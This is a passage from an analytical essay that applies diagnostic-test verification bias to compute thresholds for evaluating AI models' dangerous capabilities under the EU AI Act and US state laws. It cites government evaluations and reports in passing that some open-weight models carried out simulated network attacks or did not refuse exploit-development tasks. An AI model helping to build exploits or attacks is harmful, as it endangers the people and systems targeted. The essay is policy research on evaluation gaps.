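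P(T+ | D) = P(D | T+) × P(T+) / [P(D | T+) × P(T+) + P(D | T−) × P(T−)].

Everyone took the test, so the study measures P(T+) = 0.2 and P(T−) = 0.8 directly. The other two quantities are the shares of people with each test result who have the disease, P(D | T). The study measures these only among people who received the reference standard, which gives P(D | T, V) instead.

To get from one to the other, Begg and Greenes assume that among people with the same test result, those with the disease are as likely to be verified as those without it. Broemeling writes this as

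P(V | T, D) = P(V | T).

Applying Bayes' theorem within each group of test results then gives

P(D | T, V) = P(V | T, D) × P(D | T) / P(V | T) = P(D | T).

The verified people can therefore represent everyone with the same test result. With the numbers from the example, sensitivity is 0.667 × 0.2 divided by (0.667 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.8), or 0.133 / 0.233 = 57%. The same calculation for people without the disease gives a specificity of 0.700 / 0.767 = 91%.

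Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". The name can mislead, because doctors may verify 75% of one group and 10% of the other without violating the assumption. It fails when they choose whom to verify *within* a group by some sign of the disease that the analysis leaves out. Suppose the 40 people with normal scans had biopsies because they had worrying symptoms, and only 2.5% of the other 360 have cancer. The scan then missed 5 + 9 = 14 cancers, not 50, and its sensitivity is 83%. The correction would have lowered the estimate from 91% to 57%, which is further from the true value.

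If the researchers recorded the symptoms, they could apply the correction separately to people with and without them. They could also use multiple imputation, which fills in each missing diagnosis several times based on similar patients and combines the results. De Groot and colleagues recommend such methods and urge researchers to record anything that might affect who gets verified. But if doctors also acted on an impression they never recorded, these methods could not account for it, and researchers could not detect it from the data. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) likewise concludes that researchers cannot deduce from the data alone why values are missing.

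Without the assumption, any number of the 360 unchecked people with normal scans in the example could have cancer, and so could any number of the 25 unchecked people with abnormal scans. The sensitivity could then be anything from 12% to 94%.

### When positives and negatives get different checks

Researchers often give people who test negative a milder reference standard, such as a follow-up call, so that their diagnoses aren't missing from the data. If they then treat the two standards as interchangeable, they introduce differential verification bias.

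De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of the elbow extension test, a quick check for fractures. Patients who tested positive had an X-ray, while those who tested negative got a phone call after seven to ten days and came back for an X-ray only if they met certain criteria. A phone call can miss a small fracture that is healing by itself, and the analysis would then count that patient as a true negative.

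Against the study's plan, 181 patients who tested negative had an X-ray. De Groot and colleagues used their results to apply the Begg and Greenes correction. The corrected negative predictive value was lower than the published one and fell below the 97% the test needed to rule out fractures. But if staff ordered those X-rays for the patients whose elbows looked worst, the 181 would have had more fractures than the other patients who tested negative, and the correction would have lowered the value too much.

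Pavlou and colleagues give a similar case from a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had angiography, and the negative predictive value among them was 91%. The other 74 had no sign of a clot during a year of follow-up. Counting those 74 as free of clots raises the negative predictive value to 96%. The investigators placed the true value between the two, probably closer to 96%.

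It isn't always obvious which standard is better. Examining a removed appendix under a microscope reveals inflammation that would have cleared up without surgery, while follow-up shows which patients recover without an operation. De Groot and colleagues note that recovery may be what matters to a doctor deciding whether to operate. The two standards therefore define different target conditions, and they advise reporting accuracy separately for each.

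A weaker check on negatives makes both sensitivity and specificity look better, because it counts missed cases as correct negatives. Both errors raise the diagnostic odds ratio. In the reviews by Lijmer and by Rutjes, differential verification multiplied the ratio by 2.2 and 1.6 respectively, although the estimate of 1.6 was also compatible with no effect.

### How a few missed cases control the result

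Even when the missing-at-random assumption holds, the correction can give very different answers by chance. In the example of 500 people, doctors biopsied one in ten of those with normal scans, so the correction counts each cancer found in that group as ten. Cronin and Vickers vary the number of these cancers while keeping everything else the same.

| Cancers found in 40 biopsies after normal scans | Estimated cancers among all 400 | Corrected sensitivity |
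|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

One patient's diagnosis can move the estimate by 13 percentage points. A change of that size would not be unusual. With five cancers in 40 biopsies, the 95% confidence interval for the cancer rate runs from 4% to 27%, which corresponds to a sensitivity from about 80% down to 38%.

The last row is the most misleading, because a study that finds no missed cases appears to have proved the test perfect. Suppose that 5% of the 400 people with normal scans have cancer, so that the scan misses 20 cancers and has a sensitivity of 77%. A random sample of 40 of those 400 people would include none of the missed cancers about one time in eight.

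Cronin and Vickers tested the correction on a simulated population of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. The test gave each person a score, so they judged it by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Cronin and Vickers set the true AUC at 0.75.

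They then hid the diagnoses of about 90% of the people. The chance of verification rose from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of scores to 34% in the highest. It depended only on the score, so the missing-at-random assumption held by construction.

When they repeated this step five times on the same population, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, hardly better than guessing, to 0.852, which would indicate a good test. Of the 99 people who had the disease but scored below the median, each sample included between zero and four. The highest AUC came from the sample with four such cases and the lowest from a sample with two, so the number of cases alone doesn't explain the variation. Their scores probably matter too, because the correction gives far more weight to cases with very low scores. In the lowest tenth of scores, only about three of 500 people would be verified. If one of those three had the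 disease, the correction would infer about 167 cases in that tenth, although the whole population has only about 500.

Over 2,000 simulated studies, the average corrected AUC was 0.758, so the method had almost no systematic error. But individual results varied enormously.

| Who receives the reference standard | Middle 95% of AUC estimates | Confidence intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|
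| Everyone | 0.728 to 0.774 | 95% |
| 10%, mostly high scorers | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 10%, spread more evenly | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60%, almost none with low scores | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

Cronin and Vickers calculate that the study of 5,000 people, which verified 10% of them, mostly high scorers, was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100. In the last two rows, verifying about 500 people across the whole range of scores gave more reliable results than verifying about 3,000 people but almost none of the low scorers, so the total number of checks can be a poor guide to reliability.

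The same weakness appears in published research. In a 2004 study of a self-administered swab for cervical cancer screening, 122 of 435 women received the reference standard. The researchers found no missed cases, so the corrected sensitivity was 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have lowered it to 70%. The heart-scan study's estimate was more stable because it found 32 missed cases. Its reported corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

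The usual confidence intervals don't reveal this problem well. Bootstrapping, a common method, draws thousands of new samples from the study's own data and measures how much the estimate varies. If the data contain no missed cases, none of the new samples will either, and all of them will give a sensitivity of 100%.

### Prostate cancer below the cut-off

Doctors screen for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. In the late 1980s, they widely adopted a cut-off of 4 nanograms per millilitre (ng/ml) and recommended a biopsy to men above it. Hardly any men below the cut-off had a biopsy, and for almost two decades doctors generally believed that cancer was very rare among them.

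Doctors also searched more thoroughly for cancer in men with high PSA. Those whose first biopsy was clear often had several more over the following years, and each gave another chance to find a tumour. Men with low PSA rarely had even one biopsy.

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which ran from 1993 to 2003, provided the missing biopsies. It tested whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer, and enrolled 18,882 men aged 55 or over with a normal physical examination and a PSA of 3 ng/ml or less. During the trial, doctors recommended a biopsy if a man's PSA exceeded 4 or his examination became abnormal. After seven years, they recommended one to every man who had not been diagnosed with cancer, whatever his PSA.

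Finasteride roughly halves PSA, so the clearest results come from the men who took a placebo. *Sensitivity and specificity of prostate-specific antigen for prostate cancer detection* (2006) describes 2,950 of these men whose PSA and examinations had stayed normal throughout and who had the final biopsy. In ordinary practice, nobody would have looked for cancer in them. The biopsies found it in 449 (15%), of whom 67 had high-grade tumours, meaning that the cells looked more aggressive.

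| PSA (ng/ml) | Men with cancer |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 6.6% |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 10.1% |
| 1.1 to 2.0 | 17.0% |
| 2.1 to 3.0 | 23.9% |
| 3.1 to 4.0 | 26.9% |

The risk of cancer rises steadily with PSA, and there is no level below which men are free of it. The cut-off of 4 had seemed to be such a level largely because doctors did not look for cancer in men below it.

*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues) calculated the PSA test's accuracy from the wider placebo group. Of 8,575 men, 5,587 had at least one biopsy, and 1,225 of those had cancer.

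| PSA cut-off (ng/ml) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 38.9% |
| 2.1 | 52.6% | 72.5% |
| 3.1 | 32.2% | 86.7% |
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 93.8% |

At roughly the usual cut-off, the test missed nearly 80% of the cancers in the trial. It had appeared much more sensitive in ordinary practice. Among 2,620 men in the Albuquerque area who had both a PSA test and a biopsy between 1995 and 1998, the cut-off of 4 had a sensitivity of 86%. The AUC was nearly the same, at 0.67 in Albuquerque and 0.68 in the trial.

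Verification bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 86% and 20.5%. The trial excluded men who already had a PSA above 3, which removed many of the cancers the test detects most easily. Applying the 20.5% to men who have never had a PSA test would therefore risk spectrum bias. But about a third of the men in the analysis never had a biopsy, and if men with high PSA were more likely to have a biopsy, even 20.5% is somewhat too high.

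The finding also depends on the target condition. Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that they never cause harm. As Zepf reports in *Tips from Other Journals*, an editorial published with the trial's 2004 results argued that a 15% cancer rate was expected, given autopsy studies. It added that cancers in men with low PSA are less likely to be clinically significant, and that detecting them earlier may not help. PSA did better when Ankerst and colleagues counted only the most aggressive tumours, with an AUC of 0.83, but a cut-off of 4.1 still missed about half of those tumours.

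Researchers had tried to correct for verification bias before these results were available. A 2003 analysis by Punglia and colleagues covered 6,691 men, 705 of whom had a biopsy, and reported a corrected AUC of 0.86 for men under 60. Cronin and Vickers infer that its data included no cancers among the roughly 2,300 younger men with a PSA below 0.9. Including a single cancer from that group would have lowered the AUC to 0.78. They estimate from the prevention trial that well over 100 of those men had cancer.

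### When nobody checks a negative

The correction needs at least one verified person with a negative result. If there are none, the estimate of P(D | T−), the share of negatives with the disease, is zero cases out of zero people checked. That is undefined, so the formula can't be used. Broemeling calls this situation "extreme verification bias".

In the trial, about 251 of the 1,225 men with cancer and 270 of the 4,362 men without it would test positive at a cut-off of 4.1. If doctors had biopsied only those 521 men, they would have learned that 48% of positive results were correct. The test's apparent sensitivity would have been 100%, because every confirmed cancer would have been above the cut-off, while the other 974 cancers went undetected. Its apparent specificity would have been zero, because no man with a negative result could be confirmed as healthy. A test that caught nearly every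 cancer could have produced the same data.

The Begg and Greenes formula can be computed with only one verified negative, but the result is hardly trustworthy. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed a study in which 403 men had a PSA test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound scan. Men with at least one positive result were advised to have a biopsy. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because a computer program had flagged something on his MRI scan. The formula applies his result to the other 220, so they are all counted as cancer-free if his biopsy was clear and as having cancer if it found cancer.

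Day and colleagues recommend giving the reference standard to a random sample of people who test negative. Choosing them at random matters as much as how many are checked. In the example of 500 people, if doctors had biopsied nobody with a normal scan, sensitivity could have been anywhere from 11% to 100%. Biopsying forty of them, chosen for unknown reasons, narrows the range only to 12% to 94%. If the doctors had chosen the same forty at random, the plausible range would be about 38% to 80%.

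Cronin and Vickers note that random checks subject people with no sign of disease to procedures that most of them don't need and that may harm them. Whether this is acceptable depends on how common the disease is and how invasive the reference standard is.

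## Who gets evaluated, and what that leaves unknown

Running a dangerous-capability evaluation on a model below a compute threshold is like doing a biopsy after a negative test. The law rarely requires these evaluations. Government institutes and AI companies test some of these models anyway, but they mostly pick ones that already look impressive.

### Duties that begin at the threshold

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. It must then evaluate the model as part of a wider risk assessment, and track and report serious incidents. Providers of general-purpose models below the threshold must document them, but don't have to test them for dangerous capabilities.

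Even less information is available about open-source models below the threshold. Their providers don't have to give documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, even if it asks. They lose this exemption if the model counts as a systemic-risk model. The threshold therefore affects both whether anyone must test an open-source model and whether its provider must give the AI Office documentation.

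A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Modified models are common, but most create no new duties because fine-tuning has usually taken about 1% of the original compute. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen family is the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. If someone fine-tunes that model for hacking, the AI Act requires no capability evaluation of the original or the new version unless the Commission designates one of them.

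The Commission could fill this gap by using its power to designate smaller models, and since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to request information from providers. But someone first needs a reason to look at a particular model. The American state laws have the same structure with a threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would be flagged in the EU but not in California.

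### How government institutes choose models

Two government bodies publish many of the independent evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since 2023, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, does similar work. Both can test models that haven't crossed a compute threshold, so they could provide the missing checks on unflagged models.

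Both concentrate on models near the top of the field. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts the best result so far in each area. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They were GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out.

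CAISI has paid particular attention to the strongest Chinese models. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it was the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI also found that the model had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, so popularity doesn't explain the choice. According to NIST, its parent agency, CAISI also has an agreement to support evaluations of AI that the federal government is considering buying. That could add models selected for a different reason, but still not at random.

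Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 commentary by a former State Department official, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and calls the testing "slow and sporadic". The official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results were not published for months. The commentary also says AISI's publications covered only American systems until 2026. AISI was nonetheless testing open-weight models internally in 2025, and has since published a summary of how far they lagged. The published evaluations are therefore a selection of the tests that were run, and those tests covered only selected models.

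Testing the strongest models makes sense for an institute with limited staff that wants to find dangers early, but the results are a poor guide to the thousands of models nobody tested.

### Tests that developers choose to run

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports one of the most thorough evaluations of a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the larger of two open-weight models released that August. In its standard form, the model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, OpenAI also tried to make it as dangerous as possible.

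In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one version of gpt-oss to browse the web and work on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another on hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. Both versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level. On most of the evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without any such training.

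The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Using results this way is sensible, but if the retrained model had reached the High level, OpenAI might have kept it private, perhaps along with the evaluation. Outsiders will tend to see reassuring results from voluntary tests of released models if companies hold back the models that fail.

Other developers have published much less. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without reporting any results on cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It did more for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. GLM-5.3 is therefore at least a partial exception to Just Security's claim that Chinese developers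 neither evaluate their models rigorously nor document them extensively.

### Results near or below 10^25 FLOP

To learn what the EU threshold misses, we need evaluations of models below it. Developers seldom state a model's training compute, so someone usually has to estimate it. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, but many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the estimate should count only these "active" parameters.

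Two estimates make it safe to call gpt-oss-120b unflagged in the EU, where the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The first uses training time. OpenAI reports that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an H100's rated speed of about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to at most about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, because real runs are slower. Eight-bit arithmetic could double this ceiling and put it above the threshold. The second estimate uses model size. With only 5.1 billion active parameters, the model would have needed about 325 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, roughly ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

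V4-Pro is much harder to place. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

V4-Pro's estimated training compute would exceed the threshold if it were 3% higher, and the estimate leaves out all later training. The EU accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a provider could reasonably put the model on either side of the threshold.

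GLM-5.2 can't be placed above or below the threshold, because neither AISI nor CAISI gives its training compute. Its predecessor had 40 billion active parameters, according to *GLM-5* (2026). A model of that size would cross the threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens. Epoch AI lists two older Z.ai models as above the threshold.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
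| gpt-oss-120b | Probably below 7.5 × 10^24 | OpenAI: biology and cyber, after hostile retraining | Below "High" |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | About 5 × 10^24 for its base model | CAISI: Cybench, a cyber benchmark | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 for pre-training alone | AISI: 70 short cyber tasks | Level with a closed model five months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The same | CAISI: nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the frontier |
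| GLM-5.2 | Unknown | AISI: the same 70 cyber tasks | Level with closed models four months older |
| GLM-5.2 | Unknown | CAISI: cyber benchmarks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, also four months older |

None of these results shows a clearly unflagged model with an agreed dangerous capability. But what counts as a miss depends heavily on the test. CAISI ran gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, a closed model, on two cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Opus 4's training compute is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, at least 20 times what gpt-oss probably used. On Cybench, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and Opus 4 scored 46.9%. On CVE-Bench, they scored 42.2% and 66.7%. If a regulator defined a hazardous model as one that solves at least 45% of Cybench, both models would qualify and the EU threshold would miss gpt-oss. If the cut-off were at least 60% on CVE-Bench, only Opus 4 would qualify and the threshold would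 classify both correctly.

CAISI's scores for DeepSeek also show how quickly an evaluation of an unflagged model can go out of date. R1 scored 16.7% on Cybench, and R1-0528, an update released a few months later, scored 35.5%. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that both versions used the design of an earlier model, V3. A regulator who relied on the first test would have badly underestimated the second version, even though the design hadn't changed.

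V4-Pro is clearly behind the frontier in the outside tests. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even at release. So even if V4-Pro's training compute turned out to be below the threshold, it would probably not be a miss under the EU's relative standard. It could still be a miss for a named capability that closed models had acquired by late 2025.

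The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) comes closest to showing a dangerous capability in an open-weight model. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the same simulated attack in one of ten attempts. However, the network had no active defenders, and K3 did much worse on average than the leading American models. The assessment also doesn't give K3's training compute, so we can't tell from this result whether a compute threshold would miss such a model.

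Smaller models from the same developers are more likely to be unflagged and less likely to be evaluated by outsiders. V4-Flash, which DeepSeek released alongside V4-Pro, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, for about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The AISI and CAISI evaluations of V4-Pro don't cover it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that V4-Flash's successor, with at most 16 billion active parameters, roughly matches V4-Pro's base model on DeepSeek's own tests. The successor would need more than 100 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, so it is probably well below it. DeepSeek's comparison covers knowledge, reasoning and coding, so it doesn't show whether the model has any particular dangerous capability.

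### Efficient models can look as if they used more compute

Researchers looking for models above the threshold also tend to find the prominent ones. Epoch AI searched leading companies' recent releases, the top models on leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. By about mid-2025, it had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it thought were below that level but couldn't rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision.

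For several models, Epoch had to infer the compute from benchmark scores. This method overestimates the compute of efficient models because they score higher than their compute would suggest. These are also the models that a threshold is likely to miss. Epoch checked the method on models with known compute and found that it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 7.9 × 10^24, and a Llama-3 model at 2.0 × 10^25 instead of 6.3 × 10^24, which wrongly placed both above the EU threshold.

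Epoch calls such estimates fairly speculative and doesn't use them for reasoning models. Using them to measure a threshold's sensitivity would be circular, because a dangerous model trained with little compute could be recorded as above the threshold.

### If evaluators test only the flagged models

Evaluating only the flagged models can establish little, as the invented population of 1,000 models shows. The screen flags 60 of them. Suppose that perfect evaluations find 38 of those 60 hazardous and that nobody tests the other 940.

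An analyst who uses only the tested models would calculate a sensitivity of 38/38, or 100%, since every known hazardous model is above the threshold. The specificity would be 0/22, or 0%, since every model known to be harmless is also above it. Both figures are artefacts, because any threshold, good or bad, would produce them as long as the flagged group contained at least one hazardous model and one harmless one.

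To find out what the data really allow, let m be the unknown number of hazardous models among the 940. Then

sensitivity = 38 / (38 + m) and specificity = (940 − m) / (962 − m).

Without any further assumption, m can be anything from 0 to 940.

| Hazardous models among the 940 unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% |
| 32 (the true number) | 54% | 98% |
| 100 | 28% | 97% |
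| 470 | 7% | 96% |
| 940 | 4% | 0% |

The logical bounds are therefore 4% to 100% for sensitivity, 0% to 98% for specificity, and 0% to 100% for negative predictive value. Only the positive predictive value is known, because it depends on flagged models alone and evaluators tested all of those. It is 38/60, or 63%.

The 940 unflagged models are almost certainly not all hazardous. If at most half of them are, specificity must be between 96% and 98%, but sensitivity could still be anywhere from 7% to 100%. Without testing a single unflagged model, a regulator can therefore be fairly confident that the screen doesn't flag most harmless models, but still have almost no idea how many hazardous ones it misses.

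### Twenty prominent models

Suppose evaluators now test 20 of the 940 unflagged models. They choose the ones with the best benchmark scores and the most press attention, and find that 10 are hazardous.

The true sensitivity is 54%, but the Begg and Greenes correction would put it at 7%. Half of the tested unflagged models were hazardous, and the correction applies that rate to all 940 unflagged models, which gives 470 hazardous ones. The estimated sensitivity is then 38/508.

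| Calculation | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Using only the 80 tested models | 79% | 31% |
| Extrapolating from the 20 to all 940 | 7% | 96% |
| True values | 54% | 98% |

The corrected sensitivity is further from the truth than the uncorrected one. The missing-at-random assumption fails here because evaluators tested 10 of the 32 hazardous models (31%) but only 10 of the 908 harmless ones (1.1%). The features that made a model prominent, such as high scores on difficult tasks, also made it more likely to be hazardous. Of the 920 untested models, only 22 (2.4%) are hazardous.

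The 20 tests prove that the screen missed at least 10 hazardous models, so its sensitivity can't be higher than 38/48, or 79%. The lower bound remains 4%, because the untested models could in principle all be hazardous.

Selection can also bias the estimate in the other direction. Suppose the 20 tests came from developers who volunteered their models because they expected good results, and none of the models proved hazardous. The correction would then give a sensitivity of 100% for the same threshold. Real evaluations involve both kinds of selection, since institutes look for the most capable models and companies may decline to release models that fail. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, so there is no simple way to adjust for them.

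### The claim that no dangerous model has been missed

If evaluators test only flagged models, their results are no evidence for the claim that no dangerous model has been missed, which a regulator or company might make to defend a threshold. In the invented population, this claim means that m is zero, but the evaluators would have the same data whether m were 0, 32 or 940.

One hazardous model is enough to disprove the claim that no unflagged model is hazardous, and evaluators found ten among the 20 prominent models. Finding none would have been weak evidence for the claim unless they had tested many models. Even if they had chosen 20 unflagged models at random, they would have missed all 32 hazardous ones about half the time.

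For real models, OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss gives the claim some support. OpenAI tested a model clearly below 10^25 FLOP, in the form an attacker might create, and the model stayed below the High level. But this is one model, tested in August 2025 by a company with unusually good resources for testing. The evaluations of V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't help much, because these models may not be below the threshold.

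Published evaluations therefore neither refute the claim nor come close to establishing it. Nobody has publicly shown that a clearly unflagged model has a capability agreed to be dangerous, but few people have looked systematically.

### Public scrutiny as a substitute for evaluation

A defender of compute-based screening could reply that someone would probably notice a dangerous model even if it wasn't flagged and no regulator tested it. Developers publish benchmark scores, outside researchers examine models, and victims and journalists report harm.

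The reply is persuasive for open-weight models, because anyone can download them, retrain them and test them for years, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. Public use may also reveal a danger that a company's evaluators never thought to look for. If the target condition is actual harm, a well-documented incident is better evidence than a laboratory test.

However, flagged and unflagged models would then receive different reference standards, so the comparison would suffer from differential verification bias, as the study of the elbow test did. Flagged models in the EU get capability evaluations. For unflagged models, the evidence would be whatever happens to become public, and a lack of public information would count as a negative result.

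The table below assumes that perfect evaluations find all 38 hazardous models above the threshold, and that public scrutiny finds some of the 32 below it with no false alarms.

| Hazardous unflagged models that come to light | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 54% | 96.6% |
| 16 | 70% | 98.3% |
| 8 | 83% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 90% | 99.6% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

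The fewer hazardous unflagged models public scrutiny detects, the better the threshold looks. To correct for this, we would need to know what share of these models it detects, and we could learn that only by giving some unflagged models the full evaluation.

Public benchmarks often don't measure the capabilities that screening is meant to detect. Z.ai's launch results for GLM-5.2 included coding scores but nothing on hacking, so readers could not judge its cyber capability from them. CAISI later found that the model had some ability to develop working software exploits and did not refuse any of ten such tasks.

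The choice of benchmarks can also change the result. DeepSeek's own results showed V4-Pro performing similarly to American models about two months older. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, included two that were not public, and found V4-Pro similar to a model about eight months older. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check for setup errors, so the gap probably comes mainly from which benchmarks each organization chose.

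Press reports can exaggerate a model's abilities as well as overlook them. *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding software bugs. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57% on a benchmark of turning known bugs into attacks. Finding a bug and exploiting it are different skills, so both reports could be right. But someone who relied on the press report would be much more likely to call GLM-5.2 hazardous.

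Such false alarms would make the threshold look worse. Suppose public scrutiny correctly identifies 8 of the 32 hazardous unflagged models but also wrongly labels 3% of the 908 harmless ones, or about 27, as hazardous. The apparent sensitivity is then 38/73, or 52%. This is close to the true 54% only because the false alarms nearly offset the 24 hazardous models that scrutiny missed. About 27 of the 35 unflagged models labeled hazardous would be harmless.

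Another weakness of incident reports is that each incident has to be traced to a model. AISI points out that people can run open-weight models on private systems where nobody can monitor them, and someone who receives a convincing phishing email usually can't tell which model wrote it. Incident reports also miss hazardous models that nobody has yet misused, whereas a capability evaluation might find the dangerous capability before anyone does harm with it.

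## Revising a threshold with evidence from flagged models

Regulators who want to update a compute threshold will mostly have evidence about models that the current threshold flagged. This evidence can have both verification bias and spectrum bias, which need different remedies. Testing every model in the study sample would remove verification bias, but spectrum bias would remain if the sample differs from the population to which the regulator will apply the threshold.

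The "study sample" has to include every model that researchers compared with the threshold, even those that evaluators didn't test. Otherwise an analyst could define the sample as the 60 flagged models in the invented population and conclude that there was no verification bias because evaluators tested all 60.

The table below applies the rule to that population and assumes perfect evaluations.

| Study sample | Models evaluated | Apparent sensitivity | True sensitivity in the sample | True sensitivity in the population |
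|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 models | All 1,000 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| All 1,000 models | The 60 flagged | 100% | 54% | 54% |
| 100 large general models | All 100 | 90% | 90% | 54% |
| 100 large general models | The 54 flagged | 100% | 90% | 54% |

In the last row, verification bias adds 10 percentage points to the estimate, and spectrum bias adds another 36. Testing the other 46 large general models would remove the verification bias, but the estimate would still be far too high for the whole population.

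A legal threshold tends to produce spectrum bias and verification bias together because it determines which models developers must evaluate. Of the 60 flagged models, 54 are large general models. Only four of the 32 hazardous models that the screen misses are large general models, and the other 28 are distilled, compute-efficient or specialised. A regulator who revises the threshold using the evaluation results would therefore fit it to the kinds of model that the old threshold already caught. Evaluating ten times as many flagged models would make the results more precise, but they would still describe mostly large general models.

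### What a higher threshold would lose

Evaluations of flagged models can still show what would happen if the regulator raised the threshold. Suppose 30 of the 60 flagged models are just above the current threshold and the other 30 are well above it.

| Training compute | Models | Hazardous | Not hazardous | Evaluations per hazardous model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 30 | 10 | 20 | 3.0 |
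| Well above the threshold | 30 | 28 | 2 | 1.1 |

Raising the threshold past the lower band would lose 10 detections and save 20 false alarms. The positive predictive value would rise from 63% to 93%. Relative sensitivity, the new threshold's sensitivity divided by the old one's, is

(28 / D) / (38 / D) = 28 / 38 = 74%,

where D is the total number of hazardous models. Nobody knows D without testing unflagged models, but it cancels. The same cancellation works for false alarms. The higher threshold would raise 2 of the current 22, or 9%.

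*Comparing new and old screening tests when a reference procedure cannot be performed on all screenees* (Schatzkin et al., 1987) set out this result for pairs of medical screening tests, and *Comparing disease screening tests when true disease status is ascertained only for screen positives* (Pepe and Alonzo, 2001) developed it. In these studies, everyone takes both tests, and anyone who tests positive on either receives the reference standard. With two compute thresholds, a single measurement gives both results. Every model above the higher threshold is also above the lower one, so evaluators need to test only the models above the lower one.

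However, relative sensitivity doesn't measure the loss as a share of all hazardous models. Raising the threshold loses the same 10 detections in each of the following cases, but the drop in sensitivity depends on how many hazardous models the old threshold missed. If it missed none, sensitivity would fall from 100% to 74%. If it missed 32, as in the example, sensitivity would fall from 54% to 40%. If it missed 470, sensitivity would fall from about 7% to 6%.

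Finding each hazardous model in the lower band takes three evaluations, so the regulator should keep the threshold where it is if finding one is worth more than three evaluations. It probably is for a capability that could help someone kill thousands of people. A regulator who looked only at the positive predictive value would see a large improvement from raising the threshold and might raise it anyway.

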